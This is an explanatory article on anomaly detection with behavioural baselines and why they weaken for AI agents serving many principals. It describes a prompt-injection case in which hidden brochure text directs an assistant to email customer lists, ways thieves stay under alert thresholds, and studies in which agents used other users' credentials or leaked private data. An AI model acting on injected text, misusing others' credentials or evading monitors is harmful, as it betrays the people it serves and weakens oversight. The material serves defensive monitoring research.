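# Detecting anomalous behaviour in AI agents that act for many people

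## What is a behavioural baseline, and what is a principal?

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of an account's past activity on a computer system. Security teams compare new activity with the baseline and investigate differences. The method was developed for accounts used by individual people, who have habits, and by programs that repeat a fixed routine. Companies now also give accounts to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out their own steps. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and whose authority it uses. One agent may have hundreds of principals in a day, and an action that is right for one can be wrong for another.

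### Valid credentials and bad use

A credential, such as a password or a digital key, is used to prove an account's identity. A correct password shows little more than that somebody has it. That person may be the employee, or a thief who tricked the employee into typing it on a fake page. Even the employee may be copying the customer list in the week before leaving for a competitor. IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* calls the thief a compromised insider and the disloyal employee a malicious insider. Both can get past ordinary security tools because their traffic looks authorised.

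According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, attackers first got in by abusing credentials in 13% of the breaches not caused by error or insider misuse. Credential abuse used to be the most common way in, but software flaws have overtaken it, at 31%. The 13% figure covers only the first step, and an intruder who enters through a flaw can still collect passwords once inside. Descope, which sells login software, reports from the same study that credentials were among the compromised data in 28% of breaches.

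### From logs to alerts

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) is the practice of building baselines for people, devices and accounts and scoring departures from them. According to IBM, the research firm Gartner coined the term in 2015. UEBA extended the earlier user behaviour analytics, which covered only people, to servers, routers and other connected devices.

Dorothy Denning set out the idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), long before it was called a behavioural baseline. She hypothesised that break-ins and other abuse show up as abnormal patterns in a system's audit records, the log entries showing who did what to which object and when. Her model keeps a profile of how each "subject" normally uses each object, with rules that update the profiles and report departures from them. The model does not depend on a particular machine, weakness or type of attack, and many later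 systems built on it. The subject was typically a person at a terminal, but Denning also allowed for a process that acts on behalf of a group of users, which is close to what an AI assistant for a whole office does.

Today's products work in much the same way. Splunk, which sells one, lists four steps: extracting features from the logs, learning what is normal for each user or entity, measuring deviations, and assigning a risk score. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour. Some features are numbers, such as logins per day or megabytes downloaded. Others are times of day, the set of systems an account has accessed, or yes-or-no values, such as whether a user has ever done something before.

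Sentinel, Microsoft's security-monitoring product, shows how concrete this gets. It compiles the baseline afresh each time it needs one, from a window of past days whose length depends on the feature. An edition of its reference page from about 2024 gives these windows, among many others:

| Feature | Days of history |
|---|---|
| User performs an action for the first time | 180 |
| User connects from a country for the first time | 90 |
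| User connects with a browser for the first time | 30 |
| Action is uncommon for this user | 10 |
| User performs a burst of similar operations | 7 |
| User adds an unusual number of people to a group | 5 |

If an employee runs a certain report once a quarter, a system with a 30-day lookback window would raise a first-time alarm every quarter. A 180-day window would prevent these repeated alarms but would adapt more slowly when the employee's habits change.

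Besides the user's own past, Sentinel compares an activity with what the user's peers do and with what the whole organisation does. A peer group is a set of similar accounts or people, such as one department, whose behaviour serves as a comparison. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* says that Sentinel ranks up to 20 peers for each user based on shared security groups, mailing lists and other factors, and that small groups count for more. Two people on a mailing list of six are more likely to do similar work than two people on the all-staff list. The same page gives a query that combines two of these comparisons to find failed sign-ins from a country that is new for the user and uncommon among the user's peers.

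Learning a baseline takes weeks or months, according to Okta's *What is UEBA (user and entity behavior analytics)?*, which warns that seasonal variation can distort the result. Microsoft gives a typical training period of 7 to 21 days for simpler detections that watch particular types of event. The history also has to be mostly free of anomalies. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) explain in their survey *Anomaly Detection* that methods which learn from unlabelled records assume normal events far outnumber anomalies, and raise many false alarms where that assumption fails. If a thief was already active while the system was learning, the baseline will include some of the theft.

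### The z-score and the threshold

The simplest score for a numerical feature is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new measurement, μ is the mean of the past measurements, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they usually scatter. The z-score is therefore how many standard deviations the new measurement lies from the mean. If a salesperson has opened an average of 20 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 5, then a day with 24 records has a z-score of 0.8, which is unremarkable. A day with 60 has a z-score of 8. One of the statistical models in Denning's paper flags a measurement that lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean.

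How rare a z-score is depends on the shape of the data. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, a value more than three standard deviations above the mean turns up about one day in 740. Real counts often have a long tail, with quiet weeks and then a rush at the end of the quarter, so a threshold of three standard deviations may flag ordinary days more often than the bell curve predicts. For data of any shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 1/z² of the values lie z or more standard deviations from the mean in either direction, which is one in nine for z = 3.

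Chance alone produces alerts, even when the data follow a bell curve. A company that scores ten such features for each of 400 employees makes 4,000 comparisons a day. With a z-score threshold of 3, it should expect about five alerts a day even when nothing is wrong. Raising the threshold reduces these false alerts but lets more real misuse through. Chandola and colleagues count the false alarm rate among the main difficulties of intrusion detection, because with millions of events, a few per cent of false alarms can overwhelm an analyst. They also point out that adversaries adapt until their actions look normal. A thief who suspects that taking 60 records in a day will raise an alarm can take 25 a day, at a z-score of 1, over a longer period.

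Commercial scores are more elaborate, and they do not all measure the same thing. Microsoft says Sentinel's score, which runs from 0 to 10, reflects how improbable an activity is for a particular user, given what the system has learned about that user and their peers. IBM describes scores based on risk, where several failed logins in a short time get a low score, and plugging in several USB drives together with abnormal downloads gets a higher one. Rarity differs from harm because an activity can be unusual without being dangerous, such as an employee's first login from a holiday address, which is nearly always harmless.

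### Odd in itself, in its context, or as a sequence

Chandola and colleagues sort anomalies into three types. The first, a point anomaly, is unusual compared with the rest of the data, such as a credit card payment far above anything the cardholder normally spends.

A contextual anomaly is an event that is unusual only because of its context. Suppose someone spends $100 a week on shopping, except in Christmas week, when the bill reaches $1,000. A $1,000 bill in July is then an anomaly, but the same bill in Christmas week is not. To tell the two bills apart, a detector needs each event's contextual attributes (here, the date) as well as its behavioural attributes (here, the amount).

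The context can also be a person rather than a date. Card companies keep a profile for each cardholder and compare every purchase with it, which the survey classes as contextual detection with the cardholder as the context. A purchase that is routine across all customers may be very unusual for a particular cardholder. The method works because every transaction includes a card number, which identifies the holder. According to the survey, contextual detection depends on the contextual attributes being available, and in some domains even defining the context is hard.

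A collective anomaly is a group of related events that is odd as a whole, though each event may be ordinary. In the survey's computing example, a machine's log shows a buffer overflow (a program receives more data than it has room for), then a remote login, then a file transfer. Each event also occurs elsewhere in the log without being an anomaly. In that order, they match a typical attack from outside followed by the copying of data to another machine. A detector that scores events one at a time cannot find this sequence. To find it, a detector has to model the order of events, or at least which of them occur together.

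### Agents, their accounts and their principals

A service account is an account that a program uses rather than a person, usually for a fixed routine, such as a nightly backup, whose steps a programmer set in advance. An agent is also a program, but it works out its steps as it goes. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent works in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agent takes in instructions, fetches any further material they call for, processes the results, perhaps takes some action, and returns a response. It may go back for more tools and material several times before it finishes.

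A tool call is a request that an agent makes to an outside function, such as reading a file or sending a message. A session is the sequence of tool calls it makes for one task. Two sessions for similar tasks can differ, because later tool calls depend on what earlier ones returned. This makes it hard to decide which permissions to grant. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can hold an agent to "least privilege", meaning only the access it needs, when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. The same uncertainty makes it hard to describe the agent's normal behaviour.

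Security software also uses "principal" more loosely, for any identity that can sign in. For example, Microsoft has added the sign-ins of "service principals" to Sentinel's behaviour analytics. A service principal is a program's own identity, not that of the person the program may be working for. The distinction matters for a shared agent, which keeps one identity from session to session while the principal it acts for changes. Booth and colleagues invite comment on how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" somebody and how to bind the agent's identity to a human one, among other questions. The practical answers are delegation, in which the log names both the agent and the principal, and impersonation, in which it names only the principal.

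### An invented example: the company assistant

A hypothetical company has 400 office staff in sales, audit and human resources. They all use one AI assistant, which runs under a single identity. It can search the customer database, open personnel files and accounts, read shared documents and send email. Each working day it handles about 2,000 sessions, or five per person, and makes about 20,000 tool calls, or ten per session. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless sessions would give the security team about 20 false alerts to investigate each day.

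Such an assistant can go wrong in four ways that a detector ought to catch. The first is prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that the agent will read. A language model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Suppose a salesperson asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's brochure, and a line in the brochure, in white letters on a white page, tells the reader to look up the largest customers and email the list to an outside address. If the assistant complies, its log will show that it read a document, searched a database and sent an email. It does each of these hundreds of times a day, but the combination is unusual, and summarising a brochure doesn't require a customer search or an email. Security specialists call this indirect injection, because the text arrives through a document. In direct injection,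 the person talking to the agent types the manipulative text. Booth and colleagues ask for controls against both, and for ways to limit the damage after an injection has succeeded.

The stolen credentials may be an employee's password or the assistant's own key. A thief with an employee's password can make requests to the assistant in that employee's name, and any signs of this will be departures from what the employee usually asks for. A thief who has the assistant's key can bypass the language model and call the tools directly, with all of the assistant's access. These calls may look quite unlike the assistant's normal traffic, or the thief may deliberately imitate it.

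The third possibility is that a principal misuses the assistant. For example, a member of the human resources staff, who is authorised to open personnel files, asks it for the salary history of a neighbour who works in the sales department. No outsider is involved, and the assistant does what its principal asked. Only the reason for the request is improper, and the tool call is identical to one the same person might make for a legitimate reason.

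Finally, the assistant may make a mistake without any attack or malicious intent. Someone in sales asks it to tidy up old contacts, and it deletes 300 customers who have not ordered since spring but are still under contract. Chandola and colleagues list system breakdown as a cause of anomalies, alongside fraud and intrusion. A volume feature can detect a burst of deletions, but an error that changes one figure in one account is much harder to detect.

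## Why do baselines work for individual people and for service accounts?

A baseline amounts to a prediction that an account will go on behaving as it has before. A departure from that prediction points to misuse only if four conditions hold:

1. The account stands for one actor, either one person or one program.
2. The actor's behaviour is stable, so that what the system learned last month still applies today.
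3. The log contains enough history to show what is usual and how widely it varies.
4. Misuse looks different from normal use in at least one feature that the system measures.

A baseline usually works for a personal office account because the company issues it to one employee, whose role determines which files and systems they need. Working hours limit when they log in, and most people do the same task in much the same way each time. An intruder is after something else and doesn't know these habits. A baseline works for a service account because its program repeats the same steps until somebody changes the code or the settings.

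### An employee who opens 2,000 files

Suppose an employee has opened an average of 20 files a day over the past 60 working days, with a standard deviation of 6. One day the account opens 2,000. The z-score is (2,000 − 20) / 6 = 330, far above a threshold of 3. The baseline doesn't need to be precise to catch this, since the score would still be 66 if the true standard deviation were five times as large. A day with 35 files scores only 2.5, so it would not be flagged even if someone else were using the account.

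The amount of history matters most for such borderline days. For data that follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from n days has a typical error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 24% after 10 days and 9% after 60. With only ten days of data, a system might well estimate this employee's standard deviation at 4.5 instead of 6. It would then flag any day with 34 or more files, which happens by chance about one day in 100, compared with one in 740 for the threshold based on the correct value.

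Some features need less history than others. Microsoft's "atypical travel" detection looks for two sign-ins from places too far apart for the user to have travelled between them in the time available. It learns a new user's sign-in behaviour for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first.

### One user's commands in another user's log

A jump from 20 files to 2,000 is easy to detect. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, tested the much harder case of masqueraders. These are people who use somebody else's account and whose activity looks like ordinary work. The researchers recorded the first 15,000 commands of each of about 70 users of Unix, an operating system that people control by typing commands. For privacy, they kept only the command names, not the files the commands acted on. They chose 50 users at random as targets and used the other 20 as intruders.

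The researchers cut each target's history into blocks of 100 commands and built a profile from the first 50 blocks. They then inserted blocks from the intruders' histories into the next 100 blocks. An intruder had a 1% chance of appearing at each block and, once present, an 80% chance of staying for the next. This produced 40 intrusions, and 21 of the 50 targets had none. The researchers did not know where the intrusions were when they ran their six detection methods.

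One of the simplest methods, "uniqueness", raised a block's score when it contained commands the user had never typed before, especially if few other users typed them either. People's habits differed enough for this to work. Nearly half of the distinct commands in the training data were each used by only one person, although these commands made up just 3% of everything typed. Other methods looked at which commands tended to follow which.

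Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, later did better on the same data with naive Bayes, a method from text classification that ignores the order of commands. It estimates the probability that user u types command c as

P(c, u) = (N(c, u) + α) / (N(u) + αA)

where N(c, u) is how often the user typed that command in training, N(u) is the number of commands in the user's training data, and A is the number of distinct commands. The small constant α, here 0.01, keeps the probability of a new command above zero. If a user typed one command 500 times in training and another never, the formula makes the familiar one about 50,000 times as probable. The detector multiplies these probabilities over the whole block, does the same with a profile of all the other users, and raises an alarm if the block fits the others too much better.

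The naive Bayes figures below are Maxion and Townsend's, and the others come from the original experiment:

| Method | Sign of an intruder | Harmless blocks flagged | Intruder blocks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, with updating | Command frequencies fit other users better | 1.3% | 38.5% |
| Uniqueness | Commands new to the user and rare among others | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| IPAM | Next command hard to predict from the last | 2.7% | 58.9% |
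| Hybrid Markov | Sequence fits another user better | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Sequence-Match | Few matches with the user's past runs of ten commands | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| Compression | Block compresses badly when added to the user's history | 5.0% | 65.8% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Unusual steps from one command to the next | 6.7% | 30.7% |

These are respectable results for detectors that saw only command names, but they are too weak for everyday use. Schonlau and colleagues concluded that none of their methods could sensibly be the only defence. They also called the design a worst case, because a real intruder would probably do something stranger than another user's ordinary work. But the test was also easier than real detection in one way, because each block contained 100 commands, and Maxion and Townsend point out that a serious masquerader would probably finish in far fewer. In a preliminary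 test with blocks of ten, their method caught 50.4% of the intruders' blocks and flagged 2.1% of the harmless ones.

Maxion and Townsend ran a second experiment to find out why detectors make mistakes, testing each user as an intruder against each of the other 49. The three users who were easiest to impersonate had profiles that were second, third and fourth closest to the average of all users. About 60% of the blocks from intruders posing as these three went undetected. Changes in users' own behaviour caused most of the false alarms, and four of the 50 users accounted for 60% of them. A baseline therefore works very well for some people and badly for others in the same organisation, depending on how distinctive and steady their behaviour is.

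### Simulated insiders

Companies seldom publish logs of real thefts by their own staff. Glasser and Lindauer's *Bridging the Gap* describes how Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the firm ExactData generated artificial logs for researchers to use instead. The resulting CERT data, released in 2013, record logins, web visits, file transfers, emails and the use of removable drives. The employees are simulated and their incidents scripted, as *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) states. In one script, a user visits job sites, approaches competitors and then copies data to a thumb drive. The most widely used version, 4.2, covers 1,000 employees over about 17 months. It contains 32.8 million activities, including 7,316 abnormal ones that experts inserted across 70 employees, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025).

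Plain baselines find most of these insiders but raise many false alarms. In a test in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), they found 89% of the cases of misuse but raised 291 false alarms a day, about one for every three or four employees. Canale then combined weak signals about the same account and gave less weight to rules that fire often. This reduced false alarms to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day, but it also reduced the share of misuse cases found to 46–47%.

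Other recent results look better. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025), in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, trained a neural network only on normal behaviour, arranged as a sequence for each user. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) gives the method's accuracy as 96.61% on several versions of the CERT data combined. But accuracy is a poor measure when misuse is rare, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.98% of the individual activities in version 4.2. F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alerts that are true), is more informative. *OrgForge-IT* gives 0.89 as the best F1 its researchers knew of on version 6.2. Song and colleagues (2025) achieved it with a language model first trained on general behaviour patterns and then refined with each user's own data. Version 6.2 has only five insiders among 4,000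 employees, so the score depends on how well the method handles those five people.

In *The Cert Dataset Decade*, Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed 131 studies that used the CERT data and warned of a "performance bubble". Nearly half of the studies used version 4.2, where one employee in 14 is an insider, and less than a quarter used version 6.2, where one in 800 is. Few reported how many alerts an analyst would have to read to find an insider, or how long detection took. Jurišić and Tomičić also found that the choice of features affected results more than model complexity did.

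The CERT data may also be too easy in other ways. Insider-threat experts who rated log samples for *Chimera* (2025) consistently scored CERT low for realism, and its text is mostly meaningless combinations of words. The Chimera team generated another synthetic set of logs by having language models play the employees. According to the project's page, *Dataset and Source Code*, existing detection methods averaged an F1 of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on the new logs. The CERT results show that a baseline can detect scripted misuse when the log attributes each activity to one employee, but they are weak evidence of how often it would succeed in a real office.

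### A backup that contacts a new system

A service account might run a backup at two o'clock every morning. For 90 nights it copies data from the same three servers to the same storage system, and on the 91st it also contacts a computer outside the company. A z-score for the number of new systems contacted can't be calculated, because that number has been zero every night and the formula would divide by a standard deviation of zero. A simple rule that flags any contact with a new system works better.

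Ninety nights without a new contact do not rule out occasional harmless ones. If the chance of a harmless new contact on any night is p, and nights are independent, the chance of seeing none in 90 nights is (1 − p)^90. This falls below 5% only when p exceeds about 3/90, or 3.3%, so the log by itself is compatible with a harmless new contact as often as once a month. The alert is convincing because people also know that the program has no reason to contact a new system unless somebody has changed its instructions, and an administrator can check whether anybody has.

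The idea of profiling programs instead of people is not new. Anderson, Lunt and colleagues (1995), in *Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component*, applied the statistics of an early intrusion detection system to programs. Microsoft now does something similar for "workload identities", its term for the identities that applications use to get access to resources. Its detection of suspicious sign-ins takes between 2 and 60 days to learn a baseline. After that, it raises an alert if one or more of these properties are unfamiliar:

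- the internet address or the network it belongs to
- the country of that address
- a change between an address at a hosting company and one elsewhere
- the resource the program signs in to
- the user agent, a short text with which software identifies itself
- the type of credential

If the backup signed in to a new system that this service covers, the resource would be unfamiliar. A thief who copied the account's key and used it from another computer would probably change the address, and perhaps the country and user agent. This monitoring is valuable because a workload identity cannot perform multifactor authentication, such as confirming a login on a phone, so a thief may need only the stolen key. Microsoft warns that sign-ins after an authorised configuration change might also trigger the detection. The detection does not cover "managed identities", whose credentials the cloud platform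 manages, and the documentation gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms.

One account in the Unix experiments behaved much like a service account. It used only five different commands, and three of them made up 99.6% of its training data. Two of those three are programs that serve requests from other machines, so most of the activity was probably automatic. Because the account was so repetitive, none of the 2,450 blocks of commands from other users passed as its own in Maxion and Townsend's tests.

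Repetition only helps if the baseline measures the right thing. Canale built a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 200 people and 23 services, in which some attacks involved reading or copying unusually large amounts of data. The first set of detectors missed these attacks. Canale then added baselines for the volume each account read from each database table at each hour of the day, and for each copying route. These found 29 of 39 such cases with no extra false positives. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 bursts of copying. A large transfer is normal for a backup at two in the morning but would be odd at two in the afternoon. Because Canale added the baselines after seeing what the first detectors missed, the result doesn't show how well they would detect new attacks.

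In that simulation, the best method for attacks on people's accounts found 81% of them, and the best method for attacks on non-human identities found 58%. Service accounts were therefore not easier to protect overall, though the comparison is rough because the attacks differed and the two methods raised very different numbers of false alarms. A steady routine does not help a detector find an attack that stays within that routine.

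### New jobs and rare tasks

People change what they do for good reasons. Suppose the employee who opened 20 files a day moves to the audit department, where the work takes about 80. On the first day the z-score is 10. If the system adds each new day to its 60-day window, the mean rises slowly and the standard deviation rises faster, because the window now mixes days from both jobs. The score falls below 3 on the seventh day in the new job. By then the standard deviation has tripled to about 19, and the system will accept up to about 83 files a day, up from 38.

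The baseline adjusts in the same way if a thief is responsible for the extra files and nobody follows up the first six alerts. Leaving flagged days out of the baseline would prevent this, but then the honest auditor would set off an alarm every day. Schonlau and colleagues had a similar problem when they updated profiles only with blocks that looked clean. This lowered the average score and with it the alarm threshold, until normal variation began to look like an intruder. The effect was worst for the compression method, which did better with no updating. Comparing the employee with other auditors would shorten the adjustment, provided somebody has updated the employee's group memberships.

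Rare but legitimate access is harder for baselines to handle, because there may never be enough history. When an engineer gets a call at three in the morning to repair a database they have never touched, the hour, the system and the commands will all make them look like an intruder. In a large organisation, such first-time access is common. Canale also tested baselines on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include logins by a red team, a group authorised to test security by acting as attackers. The alarm for a user's first login to a machine went off 32,000 times a day, and the red team's logins looked like the millions of harmless first logins. A detector that did well on simulated employees was close to useless here, partly because the data came from a single kind of log with no information about who owned which machine.

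### Accounts with more than one user

Changes of job and rare tasks disturb a baseline that is otherwise sound. A shared account undermines it from the start, because there is no single actor whose behaviour the system could learn. Suppose two receptionists use one account on alternate days. One opens 20 files a day with a standard deviation of 6, and the other, who also does the filing, opens 200 with a standard deviation of 20. The variance of the account's daily count (the square of the standard deviation) is the average of the two individual variances plus the variance between the two means:

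σ² = (6² + 20²)/2 + 90² = 218 + 8,100 = 8,318

The 90 is the distance between each receptionist's mean and the joint mean of 110. The standard deviation is therefore about 91, nearly all of it due to the difference between the two people. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, the system accepts up to 383 files a day. Separate baselines would allow the first receptionist 38 files and the second 260, so the shared baseline is too loose for both. A thief could take 360 files on a typical day for the first receptionist without triggering an alert. More history would not help, because the difference between the two people would not average out.

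Yes-or-no features have a similar problem. If one receptionist works mornings and the other evenings, all of those hours are normal for the account, and so is every system either of them has used. A file that only the evening receptionist has a reason to open will not look new when the morning one opens it. Neither of the Unix studies tested shared accounts, but both contain related evidence. Schonlau and colleagues warn that the uniqueness method performs much worse if a few of another user's rare commands accidentally get into the training data. On a shared account, other people's commands are always in the training data. A blend of several people's habits is also likely to be closer to the average, and Maxion and Townsend found that users near the average were the easiest to impersonate.

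Sharing can cause false alarms as well. If two colleagues in different cities sign in to one account within an hour, the atypical travel detection flags an impossible journey. Microsoft says this alert may mean a different user is using the same credentials, but that user could be a colleague or a thief. Even when an alert is correct, the log does not show which of the people who know the password was responsible.

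Programs share accounts too. If a backup, a payroll run and a monitoring script all use one service account, connecting to the payroll database is part of that account's routine. An attacker who takes over the backup program can then read salaries without the account connecting to anything new. The usual remedy is to give each person and each program a separate account, which can then have its own baseline. An AI office assistant that works for 400 people under a single identity removes this separation, because its work for all of them goes through one account.

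## What goes wrong when one agent acts for many principals?

The receptionists' shared baseline was too loose for both of them because it mostly measured the difference between two people. An AI assistant with 400 principals has the same problem on a larger scale if it is monitored with a pooled baseline, which is one baseline for everything the agent does, whoever it acts for. Differences between principals then count as normal variation, so the detector misses sessions that are extraordinary for one principal and flags sessions that are routine for another.

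### Variation within and between principals

Let X be a measurement of a session, such as the number of records the agent reads, and let P be the principal it acts for. The law of total variance splits the variance of X in two:

Var(X) = E[Var(X|P)] + Var(E[X|P])

E[Var(X|P)] is the average variance of a principal's sessions around that principal's own mean. Var(E[X|P]) is the variance of the principals' means. The variance of a pooled baseline is the sum of the two, and the square root of that sum is the σ in its z-score.

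Suppose 90% of the company assistant's sessions are for sales staff and 10% are for auditors. (This leaves out human resources and treats everyone in a department alike.) A sales session reads 10 customer records on average, with a standard deviation of 3. An audit session reads 200, with a standard deviation of 40. The pooled mean is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29, and the two parts of the variance are:

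E[Var(X|P)] = 0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 40² = 168.1

Var(E[X|P]) = 0.9 × (10 − 29)² + 0.1 × (200 − 29)² = 3,249

The total is 3,417.1, which gives a pooled standard deviation of about 58.5. The difference between the departments accounts for 95% of the variance. Two sessions show the effect:

| Session | z-score, pooled baseline | z-score, own department's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, 100 records | 1.2 | 30 |
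| Audit, 210 records | 3.1 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 3, the pooled baseline raises an alert above 204 records. It therefore misses a sales session that reads ten times the usual number of records, and it flags an ordinary audit. A thief with a salesperson's password could take 204 records in a session without an alert. If audit sessions follow a bell curve, about 46% of them exceed 204 records, so the 200 daily audit sessions would produce about 91 false alerts. With a separate baseline for each department, the company would expect about three false alerts a day from all 2,000 sessions.

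The pooled baseline also moves when the mix of principals changes, even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose the auditors' share of sessions doubles to 20% at the end of the financial year, and the system learns a new baseline from that period. The mean rises to 48 and the standard deviation to 78, which raises the alarm point from 204 records to 282. False alerts about audits fall to about eight a day, but a thief using a sales account can now take 78 more records per session without triggering an alert.

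Yes-or-no features become less useful, as they did on the receptionists' account. Suppose the assistant opens the company's general ledger in 80% of audit sessions and in no sales sessions. It opens the ledger about 160 times a day, so opening it once more for a salesperson doesn't stand out. Alarms that detect first-time actions stop working almost entirely. If each of the 400 employees has a reason to do a certain thing once a year, the assistant does it more than once every working day, so it looks common in the assistant's history even though it would be rare in any employee's own.

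### The same read for two principals

In the sales example, a better baseline could have used the number of records as a clue, but sometimes the action contains no clue at all. Suppose a human resources officer asks the assistant for an employee's salary history to prepare a pay review, and a salesperson asks for the same file out of curiosity. The assistant has access to all personnel files and opens this one both times, using the same tool call with the same arguments.

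A detector that scores only the tool call must give both reads the same score, so it flags both or neither. At any threshold, it catches bad reads of this kind at the same rate as it flags good ones. More history or a more complex model can't change that, because the reads differ only in who asked for them.

Computer scientists have known this problem for decades as the confused deputy. A deputy is a program that acts with somebody else's authority, and it is confused when it uses one party's authority for another party's purpose. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) took the name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers used a shared compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also name a file for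 its debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler used its permission to overwrite the billing records.

Hardy explains why a simple check would not have solved this. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send their output there. Nor could it block all customer writes to its own home directory, since someone with legitimate access might want a file there. Whether a write was acceptable therefore depended on who requested it. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a given write. The bad write would also have been hard to detect as an anomaly, because the compiler routinely wrote to its home directory.

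Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would use its own token for the statistics and the customer's token for the debugging output. A customer without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested whether language-model agents become confused deputies without any attacker. The agents worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and shared a memory of notes from earlier sessions, including 763 logins. When an agent looked up notes for a new task, the top five results included another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps the task required. The agents seldom used these credentials. A DeepSeek model used them in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in three of 60 with another.

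A harder test then replaced the user's own login for one app with somebody else's and presented it as the user's record. Each of the seven models used the wrong person's account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed something in it in 4 to 15. In one run, a model bought the earbuds its user had asked for with another user's saved card, and the run passed all nine of AppWorld's checks for that task. The test was deliberately severe and doesn't estimate how often such mistakes happen, but it shows that an agent can log in with a valid credential, do the kind of task it normally does and still act for the wrong person. Comparing the earbuds purchase with a pooled baseline would be unlikely to flag it.

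Most of the misuse depended on whether the memory stated whose login it was. In otherwise identical notes, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one. Much of the misuse returned when the notes named the wrong owner. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related experiment, MemLeak, in which an agent disclosed one simulated user's entries to another because both users' entries were in the same store. Dividing the store by user prevented this kind of disclosure, as did checking who owned each entry.

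### How well do models keep principals apart?

If models reliably refused a request from the wrong principal, a detector would have fewer bad reads to find. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, set out what this would require. In their account, each user i has an authority level pᵢ, a private context Cᵢ (information that others may not be entitled to see) and a utility Uᵢ, a number for how well an action serves that user. The agent should choose the action a that solves

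maximise Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C_share, Π)

The weights wᵢ set the users' priorities. F is the set of actions that a policy Π permits, given the shared information C_share. The policy forbids revealing private information to anyone without authorisation and putting a junior user's request ahead of a conflicting one from a more senior user. Whether an action belongs to F therefore depends on whom it serves and who will see the result. A pooled baseline estimates only how often the agent takes action a, so it leaves out the information needed to tell whether the action is permitted.

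Current models are at a disadvantage when they act for several users because training data and chat interfaces usually provide a single "user" role. A system with several users has to put all their messages into that role, with a name in front of each, and the model has to work out from the text who wants what and who is allowed to have it.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three kinds of task. In the access-control task, the model guards something sensitive, such as a salary database, while authorised and unauthorised users send it requests for up to ten rounds. Some unauthorised users claim false permissions, apply pressure or play a role. The privacy score measures how well the model avoids telling them anything restricted, and the utility score measures how well it serves authorised users. In the meeting task, the model has to find a time that suits everyone. Five of the models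 scored as follows, out of 100:

| Model | Developer | Privacy | Utility | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | OpenAI | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Google | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | Anthropic | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | Anthropic | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol hardly ever leaked private information, but it failed many of the people it should have helped. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 helped nearly all of them but leaked far more. GLM-5.3 came closest to protecting privacy while still helping people. Privacy scores usually fell as conversations went on. Claude-Sonnet-5's fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, a decline that a single test question would have missed.

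These tests put several principals into one conversation, but the company assistant has a separate session for each. The researchers therefore reran the access-control task on four older models with each user alone. All four served authorised users better, by 2.6 to 39.2 points, but the effect on privacy was mixed. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's privacy score rose from 78.3 to 89.6, while GPT-5.2, which had leaked nothing in the shared conversations, leaked in 32% of episodes when it was alone with the attacker. The researchers suggest that the legitimate users had kept the model's attention on the policy. Separate sessions therefore don't guarantee that a model will enforce the rules.

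Scheduling meetings gave a clearer result. The four models' success rates were 15 to 32 percentage points higher when one organiser spoke for everybody, with the same calendars and constraints. The models had more trouble keeping track of several principals than finding a free hour. However, the users in all these tests were simulated, and changing the model that played them lowered the success rate for meetings by 3 to 28 points.

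*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) takes permission decisions away from the model. Its harness, the software around the model, works out what each user may see before the model starts. It then runs a separate copy of the model for each user and checks every reply for restricted text. On the access-control task with ten rounds, the harness raised a DeepSeek model's privacy score from 0.926 to 1.000 and its utility score from 0.597 to 0.989, both out of 1. A GPT model's utility rose from 0.257 to 0.589, which still left many authorised requests unanswered.

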